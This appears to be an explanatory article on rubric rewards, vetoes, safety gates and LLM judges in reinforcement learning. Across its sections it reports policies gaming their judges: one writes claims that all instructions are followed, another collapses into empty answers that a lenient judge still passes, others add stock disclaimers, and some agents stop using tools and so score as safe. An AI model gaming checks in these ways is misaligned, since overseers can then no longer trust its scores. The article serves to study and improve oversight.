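| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
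| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one extra item gains about 6 points under the weighted sum. Under ProRubric, the effects of the two edits roughly cancel out. The failure clauses seem to cause the penalty for the unnecessary test, since grouping alone barely penalises it.

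None of the three rewards falls much when an answer loses the key recommendation. For the two grouped rewards, this may be because the untrained model's answers had often already failed the relevant group. As with a score already below a pass mark, doing worse in that group doesn't lower the reward any further.

Adding relevant material that nobody asked for raised the score by 22.7 points under the weighted sum, much more than naming an item did. ProRubric didn't remove this incentive. In 35 medical cases where the researchers controlled the amount added, such material at the end of the answer raised the weighted sum by 41 points and ProRubric's reward by 49. This helps explain why ProRubric's responses remained so long.

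### Where the effect is weak

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. They compared the domains on four general criteria: whether a response deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out useless material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Untrained score | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
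|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In writing, the weighted sum improved the responses, and two judges that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In dialogue the loss was small, and both judges also preferred the trained policy. In science the judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided comparison, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of them. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, so which answers are better depends on how much a reader values completeness.

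The edit test explains part of the pattern. In medicine, just naming an item earned 32% as much as adding real substance. In dialogue it earned 13% as much, and in writing and science it had no detectable effect. Mentioning the topic doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires a derivation. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics also have about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so it isn't clear whether the subject or the type of rubric matters more.

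Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, which measures how fully a response covers a research question, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9.

### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

A hard condition suits instruction-following, because a user who sets six requirements usually wants all six met. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with their three rewards and counted a test response as correct only if it met every criterion. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the whole conversation.

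| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier turns | System prompt | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

Stricter rewards had higher published averages, but the hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the published 55.7, which would put it below the fractional reward. The hybrid's score for complex requests is also 55.7, so the published average may be a copying error. The fractional reward did best on instructions from earlier turns, by 8 points, but scored well below the untrained model on complex requests. Such large differences in opposite directions make it hard to attribute the averages to strictness alone.

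The test favours the all-or-nothing reward, because both give no credit for meeting nine criteria out of ten. He and colleagues note this match and call the comparison preliminary. The comparison shows that a developer who needs every instruction followed can train for that directly, but not that users would prefer the resulting responses when partial success is still useful.

With an all-or-nothing reward, failing any added criterion also voids the whole score. Early in their project, He et al. found that the policy had begun to write lines such as "all instructions are followed", which could mislead the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against artefacts such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. A response that failed either got no reward, and they report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

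### Vetoes on selected criteria

Most rubrics mix essential and optional criteria, so a less drastic choice is to void the score only when one of a few chosen criteria fails. *CARE* reserves these vetoes for criteria that prohibit a known way of gaming the rubric. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, which met a criterion that asked only for "a script". *CARE* added a veto criterion that required a broadcast script. If the rubric has six criteria and the code fails only the new one, averaging gives it 0.83 and the veto gives it 0.

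The comparison between averaging and the veto used Qwen2.5-7B-Base and a version of *CARE* that adds or rewrites criteria only when it detects gaming. All four tests in the table measure how well a model handles open-ended requests or follows instructions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
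| New criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 5.1 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New criteria, veto | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 5.7 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto beat averaging on every test, though some differences were small. This comparison is cleaner than those in the other experiments because only the treatment of the new criteria was meant to differ.

The last row shows the effect of less reliable veto criteria. *CARE* normally compares the policy's best response with a reference answer before deciding that it has gamed the rubric, and human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of those decisions. Without reference answers, they agreed with only 67.1%, and the policy did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than one trained on the original rubric with no vetoes. *CARE* acknowledges that a veto amplifies a wrongly specified constraint, and this result suggests that the harm can exceed the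 veto's benefit.

The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* can cancel the content reward of a response with only small defects, because the method first rescales each criterion's scores within the group of responses. If every response scores well above the failing threshold on a criterion, the worst becomes 0.5 and the best becomes 1. Two partly satisfied essential criteria are enough to trigger the gate, so a response that scores 0.95 on both can lose all its content reward if another response in the group scores 1.0 on both. The rescaling does keep the gate from becoming useless once most responses are good.

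The full method raised a vision-language model's average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. The method also includes better verification and more detailed rubrics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

### Judge errors multiply across a checklist

If failing any one of many criteria voids the score, the judge has many chances to reject a good response. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a response meets and wrongly passes 10% of those it doesn't, and that these errors are independent. With ten criteria, a perfect response passes with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. A response with one real failure passes with probability $0.97^9 \times 0.10$, or 8%.

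| Criteria that must all hold | Perfect response passes | Response with one failure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 10% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% |
| 10 | 74% | 8% |
| 30 | 40% | 4% |

A perfect response is 9.7 times as likely to pass as one with a single failure, however long the checklist is, but a longer checklist passes fewer responses and rejects more good ones. The share of passes that are flawed also depends on the mix of responses. If 10% of responses are perfect and the other 90% have one failure each, nearly half of those that pass a ten-criterion checklist are flawed. A policy near the start of training, with few perfect responses, could therefore learn a good deal from false passes.

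A weighted sum has its own problems with the same judge. With ten pass/fail criteria of equal weight, a response that fails one still gets 90% of a perfect response's score.

| Result of the comparison | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response scores higher | 73% | 68% |
| Tie | 22% | 30% |
| Flawed response scores higher | 4% | 2% |

The all-or-nothing rule misses more real differences but gets the order wrong less often. This gives some support to He and colleagues' suggestion that fractional rewards may contain more noise from errors on individual criteria. Their judge had an F1 score of only 0.728 against human verdicts, yet the all-or-nothing reward still improved the policy.

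A judge's independent random errors tend to average out over many updates, but systematic errors don't. If a judge always misreads a correct but unusual way of stating a dose, and that criterion is worth a tenth of the points, a weighted sum deducts that tenth from every response that uses the phrasing. An all-or-nothing rule gives those responses zero, which trains the policy to avoid the phrasing.

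A judge's errors build up across the criteria in a rubric. In the audit reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the trained judge was right on 95.0% of criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though the rubrics averaged just over three criteria. That is close to the 85% or so that independent errors would give.

Requiring a response to meet many criteria at once also leaves little signal for training. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently, only 2.8% of its responses meet all ten. About 80% of groups of eight responses would then contain no pass, and the policy would learn nothing from them. If the same criteria are split into sets of three, three and four, more than 99% of the sampled groups contain responses with different rewards. In the medical experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found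 that 63% to 66% of groups had identical rewards when ProRubric merged all the criteria into a single condition. Even so, coverage fell by only 1.5 points, and appropriateness didn't fall at all.

Choosing suitable prompts reduces the problem. The vision-language researchers dropped a training example if all eight initial responses already earned some credit on every essential criterion. This left about a quarter of the examples in one dataset and 60% in another.

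### A veto that only removes the gain

A veto doesn't have to void the whole score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators using a model of human preferences and rubric scores for following the prompt. The preference model had exploitable biases. It could encourage garbled text that nobody had asked for, and the generators drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt requested a cartoon. The researchers built a detector for each known problem and had a language model decide in advance which detectors applied to a prompt, so that a request for a photograph wouldn't trigger the photorealism detector.

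When a detector fires, the preference score $z$ becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

where $v$ is 1 if any applicable detector has found a violation and 0 otherwise. The preference scores are standardised, so an average image scores 0. An image with garbled text and a score of +1.2 drops to 0, but one with a score of −0.4 stays there. Simply multiplying by zero, as in *CARE*, would raise the second image's score and reward the violation.

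Ban and colleagues give no bonus to an image that passes the detectors, so that the policy can't gain just by learning to satisfy them. This protection is only partial, because training compares images with one another, so lowering one image's score improves the relative position of the rest. The veto is also mild. The image with garbled text still outranks a clean image with a preference score of −0.2, and it keeps all its points for following the prompt. A false alarm therefore does little harm, which makes this design better suited to detectors that make mistakes than to violations that nobody should accept.

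The full recipe raised one model's rating on a public leaderboard from 1,133 to 1,202, based on blind votes by users. Gains in human votes are more convincing than gains on the training reward, but this gain reflects the whole recipe, not just the veto.

### A hard zero for harmful advice

Financial advice calls for a stronger condition, because a business that follows a bad recommendation could lose its main source of income. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-27B with a rubric of ten quality criteria and a safety gate. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. A recommendation that would significantly harm the business scores 0. For any other recommendation, the score is the share of quality criteria it meets. Overlong reasoning then lowers the score by up to 0.2.

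A hard zero gives harmful advice the same score as harmless advice that meets none of the quality criteria. The study also gives −0.5 to any output that a program can't parse, so a malformed recommendation scores lower than a dangerous one. The formatting penalty has a practical purpose, because outputs had collapsed in early runs, but a developer who considers harm the worst outcome would need to give harmful advice the lowest reward.

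One veto also changes the advantages GRPO assigns to the rest of the group. The study sampled 12 recommendations per prompt. Suppose six score 0.9 and six score 0.8, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If one of the weaker six is unsafe and drops to 0, its advantage becomes −3.25, while the recommendations scoring 0.9 get +0.48 and the remaining five scoring 0.8 get +0.07. GRPO then pushes the policy strongly away from the harmful recommendation, but the gap in advantage between good and mediocre advice shrinks to about a fifth of its former size.

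Training raised the average score from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10. Ben Shoham and colleagues also matched the model's recommendations to past actions by businesses. The share matched to actions estimated to reduce profit growth fell from 19.4% to 15.5%. They credit the gate with part of this improvement, but the comparison is with the untrained model, so the ten quality criteria could also have produced it.

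The scores limit how often the gate can have fired in the evaluation. Each unsafe recommendation counts as 0 and no other can exceed 10, so the judge can have found at most 15% unsafe before training and at most 5% afterwards. The low rate after training could mean that the model had learned to avoid harmful advice, or to write advice in which the judge no longer noticed the harm.

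## How does a safety gate come to approve nearly everything?

As in the financial-advice experiment, there are two possible explanations when a gate passes 99% of responses. The model may almost always be safe, or the judge may be poor at recognising unsafe responses. Training against a gate tends to produce a mixture of the two, because it removes the unsafe responses that the judge detects and keeps those it misses. Experiments have found judges that approve faulty and even empty responses, though the rate varies enormously with the judge and the task.

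### What a 99% pass rate can hide

The arithmetic comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, who studied judges that label each response valid or invalid. If a share $g$ of responses is good, the pass rate is

$$P = g\,a + (1-g)(1-c)$$

Here $a$ is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and $c$ is its catch rate, the share of bad responses that it rejects. If the judge accepts every good response, the rejection rate is the share of bad responses multiplied by the catch rate. The table shows what a 99% pass rate would mean for a safety gate in that case.

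| Catch rate | Unsafe share of all responses | Unsafe share of passed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 4% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

False alarms widen the range further. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of safe responses, its pass rate is 99% even when the model never writes an unsafe one. A 99% pass rate is therefore compatible with any share of unsafe responses, from none to all.

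A developer can narrow this down by measuring the catch rate on responses known to be unsafe, including planted failures. The measurement needs to cover the kind of responses the current model writes, because training can change the catch rate even if the judge stays the same.

### Training leaves the failures that the judge misses

Suppose that before training, 70% of a policy's responses are safe, 20% are unsafe in ways the judge detects, and 10% are unsafe in ways it misses. As in the earlier idealised case, training removes rejected responses without changing the proportions among those that pass. The last column shows the policy when its pass rate reaches 99%.

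| | Before training | At a 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 86.6% |
| Unsafe, rejected | 20% | 1% |
| Unsafe, passed | 10% | 12.4% |
| Judge's catch rate | 67% | 7% |

The policy has become safer overall, but it writes more undetected unsafe responses than before. A developer who relied on the original catch rate of 67% would conclude from the 1% rejection rate that 1.5% of responses are unsafe, when in fact 13.4% are.

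Actual training could turn out better than this if learning to avoid the failures the judge detects also teaches the policy to avoid similar ones the judge misses, or worse if the policy learns to mislead the judge.

Once nearly every response passes, the gate also has little influence on training. With a pass-or-fail reward, the responses in most groups all get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. With a veto, the gate multiplies nearly every weighted sum by 1, so training continues on the other criteria almost as if there were no gate.

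In the headache example, a judge that accepts "ask your pharmacist" as the warning scores the incomplete reply the same as the complete one. If the policy learns to end every reply this way, training no longer favours the reply that tells the patient about the danger, and the problem does not show up in the pass rate.

### Safety criteria that a stock sentence satisfies

With some safety criteria, this can happen even without a lenient judge. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires the response to advise consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action. One sentence meets this criterion for almost any medical question, and the policy can add it without identifying what is dangerous about the case.

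Criteria that ask for such disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight in their medical rubrics. In the run with the strong judge, the trained policy met these criteria much more often, but the panel's rubric-free safety rating (out of 7) didn't improve. The table also includes HealthBench results.

| | Medical rubrics | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of disclaimer criteria | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Disclaimer criteria met before training | 25.6% | 45.4% |
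| Disclaimer criteria met after training | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Safety rating before training | 5.76 | 5.11 |
| Safety rating after training | 5.61 | 5.14 |

On the medical rubrics, disclaimers account for about a fifth of the rise in the rubric score, well over their share of the weight. The panel's instructions include appropriate caveats as part of a top safety rating, so one might have expected the extra disclaimers to raise that rating. They may have been too generic to help, or they may have helped a little while the longer responses introduced new mistakes. The averages can't separate these effects.

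A disclaimer can help, since a patient who asks a pharmacist because of it may learn about the interaction with warfarin. But checking for one makes a poor gate, because a policy that adds the same sentence to every reply will pass whether or not the rest of the reply is safe. A criterion that requires the reply to advise against taking ibuprofen with warfarin is harder to meet with a stock sentence, provided the judge is set to require both drug names.

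### Judges that accept too much

Jain and colleagues measured how often judges detect bad work. They took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had language models write feedback on them. Fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts provided the correct labels for the feedback from six of the models.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves everything would be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for one that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones.

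A simple model of leniency in *Judging the Judges* (2024) helps to interpret these rates. It assumes that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability $k$ and otherwise guesses, approving with probability $y$ whatever the response contains. The acceptance and catch rates are then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,y \qquad\qquad c = k + (1-k)(1-y)$$

Adding the two equations gives $k = a + c - 1$. For the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, $k$ is 0.21 and $y$ is 0.95. This judge behaves as if it applied the criteria to about a fifth of the items and approved 95% of the rest. Real judges probably don't divide items this neatly, since some errors are easier to notice than others.

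Other tests have found much higher catch rates. Mahmoud and colleagues report how often various judges wrongly credited a medical criterion, as a share of all verdicts. Their untrained policy failed to meet about 70% of criteria by weight, which gives estimated catch rates of roughly 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 85% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In both medicine and science, all seven judges outside the reference panel wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, did the opposite.

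The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. For many of the medical criteria, the judge checks whether a particular statement is present, and it is easy to tell when the policy has left it out. To judge feedback on code, the judge has to find the mistake in a plausible explanation. Deciding whether advice would harm someone is probably closer to the code task, so a high catch rate on a checklist may not carry over to a safety gate.

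The judges in the code study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can still overlook errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests judges by inserting a fallacy into a response, which should change a careful judge's verdict. The median 2026 language model in that study kept the same verdict 93% of the time. When the original prompt was repeated, the median judge gave the same verdict 99% of the time, so random variation explains little of this result. The test does not measure how often these judges would pass an unsafe response, but it suggests that they can overlook serious flaws.

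### Blind spots that several judges share

Using several judges helps less than expected if they make the same mistakes. If each of the 14 judges in the code study had independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, only about 2% of it would have got past all of them. Jain and colleagues found that about 26% of it did.

A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected still caught only 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

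*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that majority voting did little to improve reliability, because the votes weren't independent. Stronger judges were less biased in its tests, but still biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict 32% of the time for the smallest judge and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the time for models from the MiniMax family. A piece of harmless, generic padding also influenced the stronger judges less. This is encouraging for safety gates that process boilerplate, though the judges were comparing pairs of answers instead of deciding whether one was safe.

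The judge can also share the policy's blind spots. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites earlier work showing that judges can favour their own outputs and those of related models. A policy and a judge from the same family may have learned the same false claim about a drug. If so, the judge passes the policy's wrong advice, and training can't correct the mistake through the gate.

### A training run that ended in empty answers

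In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a judge approving worthless responses. They were training a policy on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied yes or no to whether the response matched the reference. The policy received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

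During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the questions and wrote only short phrases that normally introduce a solution. The judge kept giving these phrases a positive reward even though they contained no solution to compare with the reference.

In an invented example, a genuine attempt at a hard question succeeds 40% of the time and the judge accepts an empty introduction 70% of the time, so the policy earns more reward by writing the introduction. Once it writes almost nothing else and the judge passes all of it, the reward does not push the policy back toward genuine attempts.

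Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no useful content, including some that were only punctuation or a blank space. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 51.4% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0%, so a larger judge is not necessarily harder to fool. Asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

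This shows that a policy can have a high pass rate after it has stopped doing the task, although this wasn't a safety gate and recent judges may be much harder to fool with an empty response. The collapse was unusually easy to notice because the responses became very short and the KL divergence from the original policy rose sharply. A policy that keeps writing full-length medical answers and adds a disclaimer to each would leave fewer signs.

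### When the gate checks the form of a response

Empty behaviour can look safe on tests that check only for harmful actions. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that can act through software tools) with a rubric reward that covered tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. They compared this method with four others. The table shows some of the results and labels each method by its training signal.

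Average risk combines the results of four safety tests, and lower is better. Tool use is the score on a standard test of calling software functions, and higher is better.

| Model | Training signal | Average risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | fixed pairs of good and bad responses | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | rubric reward | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | none | 37.1 | 68.4 |
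| GLM-4.7-Flash | simple rules | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | safe/unsafe verdict from a guard model | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | fixed pairs of good and bad responses | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | rubric reward | 28.2 | 71.0 |

For each of these models, the agent with the lowest risk score no longer works. These agents repeated text or failed to call tools, and an agent that can't use its tools rarely causes harm through them. Loye and colleagues marked such runs as failures and reran them with two more random seeds. A release gate based only on average risk would have ranked these broken agents above the working ones.

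The simple rules show how a reward can encourage this. On a harmful request, the agent earned the reward by refusing without calling a tool. On other requests, it had to call a tool. The training set held 2,000 harmful requests, 235 ambiguous ones and 118 harmless ones, so an agent that refused everything could have earned the full reward on 85% of them. This incentive doesn't always cause collapse, since the two Qwen models didn't collapse under these rules, but the rules reward an empty refusal as much as a well-reasoned one.

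An agent's action may also be harmful when its text looks harmless. In one test case, a user asked agents to clear unnecessary files. Most of the agents trained with other methods deleted files that might have been impossible to recover, while the one trained with the rubric reward asked for confirmation. A judge that reads only a polite final message about the cleanup could easily approve the deletion.

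A perfect score on a safety test may apply only to the kind of failure that the test covers. After training with the rubric reward, Qwen3-14B scored 0.0 for harm on a test of openly malicious requests and 0.0 on a test of instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a third test, which inserted malicious instructions directly into the prompt, attacks succeeded 78% of the time. A gate based on either of the first two tests would have approved an agent that was still highly vulnerable.

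### Fewer zero scores, with three possible explanations

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions generated from scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the source passage and a rubric, while the policy received only the question. Rewards could range from 0 to 1. The share of responses that scored 0 fell steadily throughout training, which is consistent with either reading of a rising pass rate.

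The policy may have learned to answer better. Its average reward on questions not used in training rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A judge with the source passage can also catch factual errors it might otherwise miss. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%.

The policy may also have learned what this particular judge credits. The same judge scored answers to both the training and held-out questions, so the held-out reward can't rule this out. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had not yet compared the judge with human graders or other judges. The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. The untrained model scored about what random guessing would on a four-option test, so some of the gain could come from following the answer format more reliably.

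Their system also gave a score of 0 whenever the judge's output had the wrong format. A more mundane explanation is therefore that the trained policy's responses were easier for the judge to process, which could reduce the number of zeros without any change in quality. Counting format errors separately would test this. Rescoring saved responses from the beginning and end of training with a different judge would help separate the other two explanations.

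All three may have contributed. The same problem arises when a safety gate rejects fewer responses as training continues, and there is usually not even a test like GPQA to check the gate against, because no answer key exists for whether advice is harmful.

### People who approve the judge's verdicts

Developers can require a person to sign off the gate's result, but what this adds depends on what the person reads. Suppose the policy in the earlier example, with its 99% pass rate, writes 10,000 responses. The gate rejects 100 and passes 9,900, of which about 1,240 are unsafe. A reviewer who sees only the rejections or the pass rate cannot find any of those 1,240.

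Checking the rejections can even weaken the gate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge in the code study, catching 53.5% of invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of valid feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, about four out of five of its rejections would be mistakes. A reviewer would be right to overrule most of them, and might reasonably ask for a more lenient judge. A more lenient judge would avoid many false alarms, but could also let through more invalid feedback.

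Jain and colleagues estimate that human experts spent 200 hours labelling the feedback from five models, or a little over two minutes per item. At that rate, checking the 9,900 passed responses would take about 390 hours. A reviewer who approves them in an afternoon is accepting the judge's verdicts without checking them properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

Reviewing a random sample of the passed responses takes far less work. If one in eight is unsafe, as in the example, a reviewer who reads 50 will almost certainly find at least one. If only 1% are unsafe, the reviewer needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. These figures hold only if the reviewer reliably recognises unsafe responses, which could be less likely if they see the judge's approval first.

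People may also contribute more by revising the criteria than by approving the verdicts. In a sample of 200 of their training tasks, Loye and colleagues found that human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than rubrics written by language models. They think the revisions mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague. A vague criterion affects every response the judge scores, so correcting it once can do more than overruling individual verdicts.

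### A gate that rarely rejects may still be working

A safety gate that rarely rejects anything may still be working. The policy may have learned from the gate early in training to avoid unsafe responses, and the gate may continue to keep it from producing them again. Under GRPO, even one rejection in a group of passes has a strong effect. Replacing such a gate because of its low rejection rate would be a mistake.

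A gate may also approve nearly everything because developers know an unsafe model won't pass and fix its problems before submitting it. The official record would then show few rejections even if the gate had prevented several bad releases. Records of the developers' earlier tests could support this explanation, especially if they show specific failures that were later corrected.

The most direct evidence of whether a gate used in training prevents unsafe responses would come from removing it. A developer could continue training two copies of the same policy, one with the gate and one without, and have independent reviewers check both for unsafe responses. If unsafe responses became more common only in the copy without the gate, the gate had been preventing them. If both copies stayed equally safe, the gate might have been useless, or earlier training with it might have made the policy's safe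 behaviour stable enough to persist without it.

Loye and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they left out parts of the reward from the start of training instead of removing them later. The full reward gave a safety score of 84.1% across their four tests. The score fell to 72.1% without the criteria for the final response and to 78.4% without those for the choice of tools, so both sets of criteria seem to have made the agent safer. Leaving out the criteria for tool inputs raised the safety score to 90.3% but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8 points.

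## What happens when a system may revise until the judge passes it?

A judge that passes few bad responses may still let one through if a system can keep trying. A developer can do this without training the model, by sampling many responses and keeping the best, having a program rewrite the model's instructions until scores rise, or having an agent revise its work until the judge accepts it. In experiments, some of the resulting gains also appear under other judges, while others come from phrasing that one judge favours. Judges that see an earlier failing score often score more harshly, which blocks good revisions as well as bad ones.

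### Repeated attempts at a fallible judge

Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad replies to the warfarin question, and a model that can't write a good reply submits ten. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one reply passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} = 0.65$$

Verdicts on similar replies are rarely independent, which makes extra attempts less useful. If the judge always passes the model's bad replies on one question in ten and always rejects them on the rest, the chance of a bad reply passing stays at 10% however many attempts the model makes. The correlation is milder if bad replies pass 2% of the time on half the questions and 18% on the other half. Feedback makes extra attempts more useful, because an agent that learns from each rejection what the judge accepts might raise its chance of passing by, say, 5 percentage points per attempt.

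| Attempts allowed | Same verdict every time | Rates of 2% and 18% | Independent verdicts | Rising 5 points per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 27% | 39% |
| 5 | 10% | 36% | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 52% | 65% | 98% |

If the model sometimes writes good replies, more attempts also produce more good replies that pass. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that resampling can't reduce the chance that a fallible verifier accepts a bad reply. The share of accepted replies that are bad can even rise, because the easy tasks pass early and the hard ones remain.

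For example, suppose the model answers well 80% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The judge passes every good reply and 10% of bad ones. The share of accepted replies that are bad rises from 12% with one attempt per question to 30% with up to ten.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks. They used a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to expose false passes. Assuming that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, they found that the best limit for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models was five attempts or fewer, even if computing were free. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on these problems, and unit tests fail in different ways from LLM judges, so the limit of five doesn't carry over to rubric scores.

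### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-n selection compares all n responses instead of stopping at the first one that passes, so a response that the judge overrates can displace a good one. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through a model with only five possible outputs and two imaginary judges.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
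|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average quality is 0.31. Judge A overrates two rare outputs, so selection helps at first. Quality peaks at 0.68 with n = 8 but falls to 0.29 by n = 100, because output e appears in 39% of sets of 100 and wins whenever it appears. Judge B overrates the most common output, and quality drops to 0.18 with n = 2. A small n therefore protects against a judge that overrates rare outputs, but not against one that overrates common outputs.

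*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern with real models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a reward model chose among n responses, accuracy improved and then declined as n grew. The problems have known answers, so the measured decline doesn't depend on a second judge's opinion.

### Prompts rewritten to raise a judge's score

Automatic prompt optimisation edits a model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on law exam questions from LEXam. Over six rounds, a model read the answers that scored worse than before, described what had gone wrong and edited the prompt. The researchers optimised separate prompts for a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. They then had both judges score answers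 to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over LEXam's original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering | Lenient judge's prompt, lenient score | Lenient judge's prompt, strict score | Strict judge's prompt, strict score | Strict judge's prompt, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
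| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

Every prompt also raised the other judge's score, so the gains didn't come only from one judge's quirks. For three of the four models, the strict judge even rated answers written with the lenient judge's prompt higher than answers written with its own.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The strict judge's feedback led to prohibitions and rules for particular cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case, while the lenient judge's led to general outlines for a legal answer. They recommend optimising with a permissive judge, but a comparison of two judges is weak evidence for that, since Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differ in more than strictness. Both judges may also score neatly structured answers more highly, and the experiment had no human graders to rule this out.

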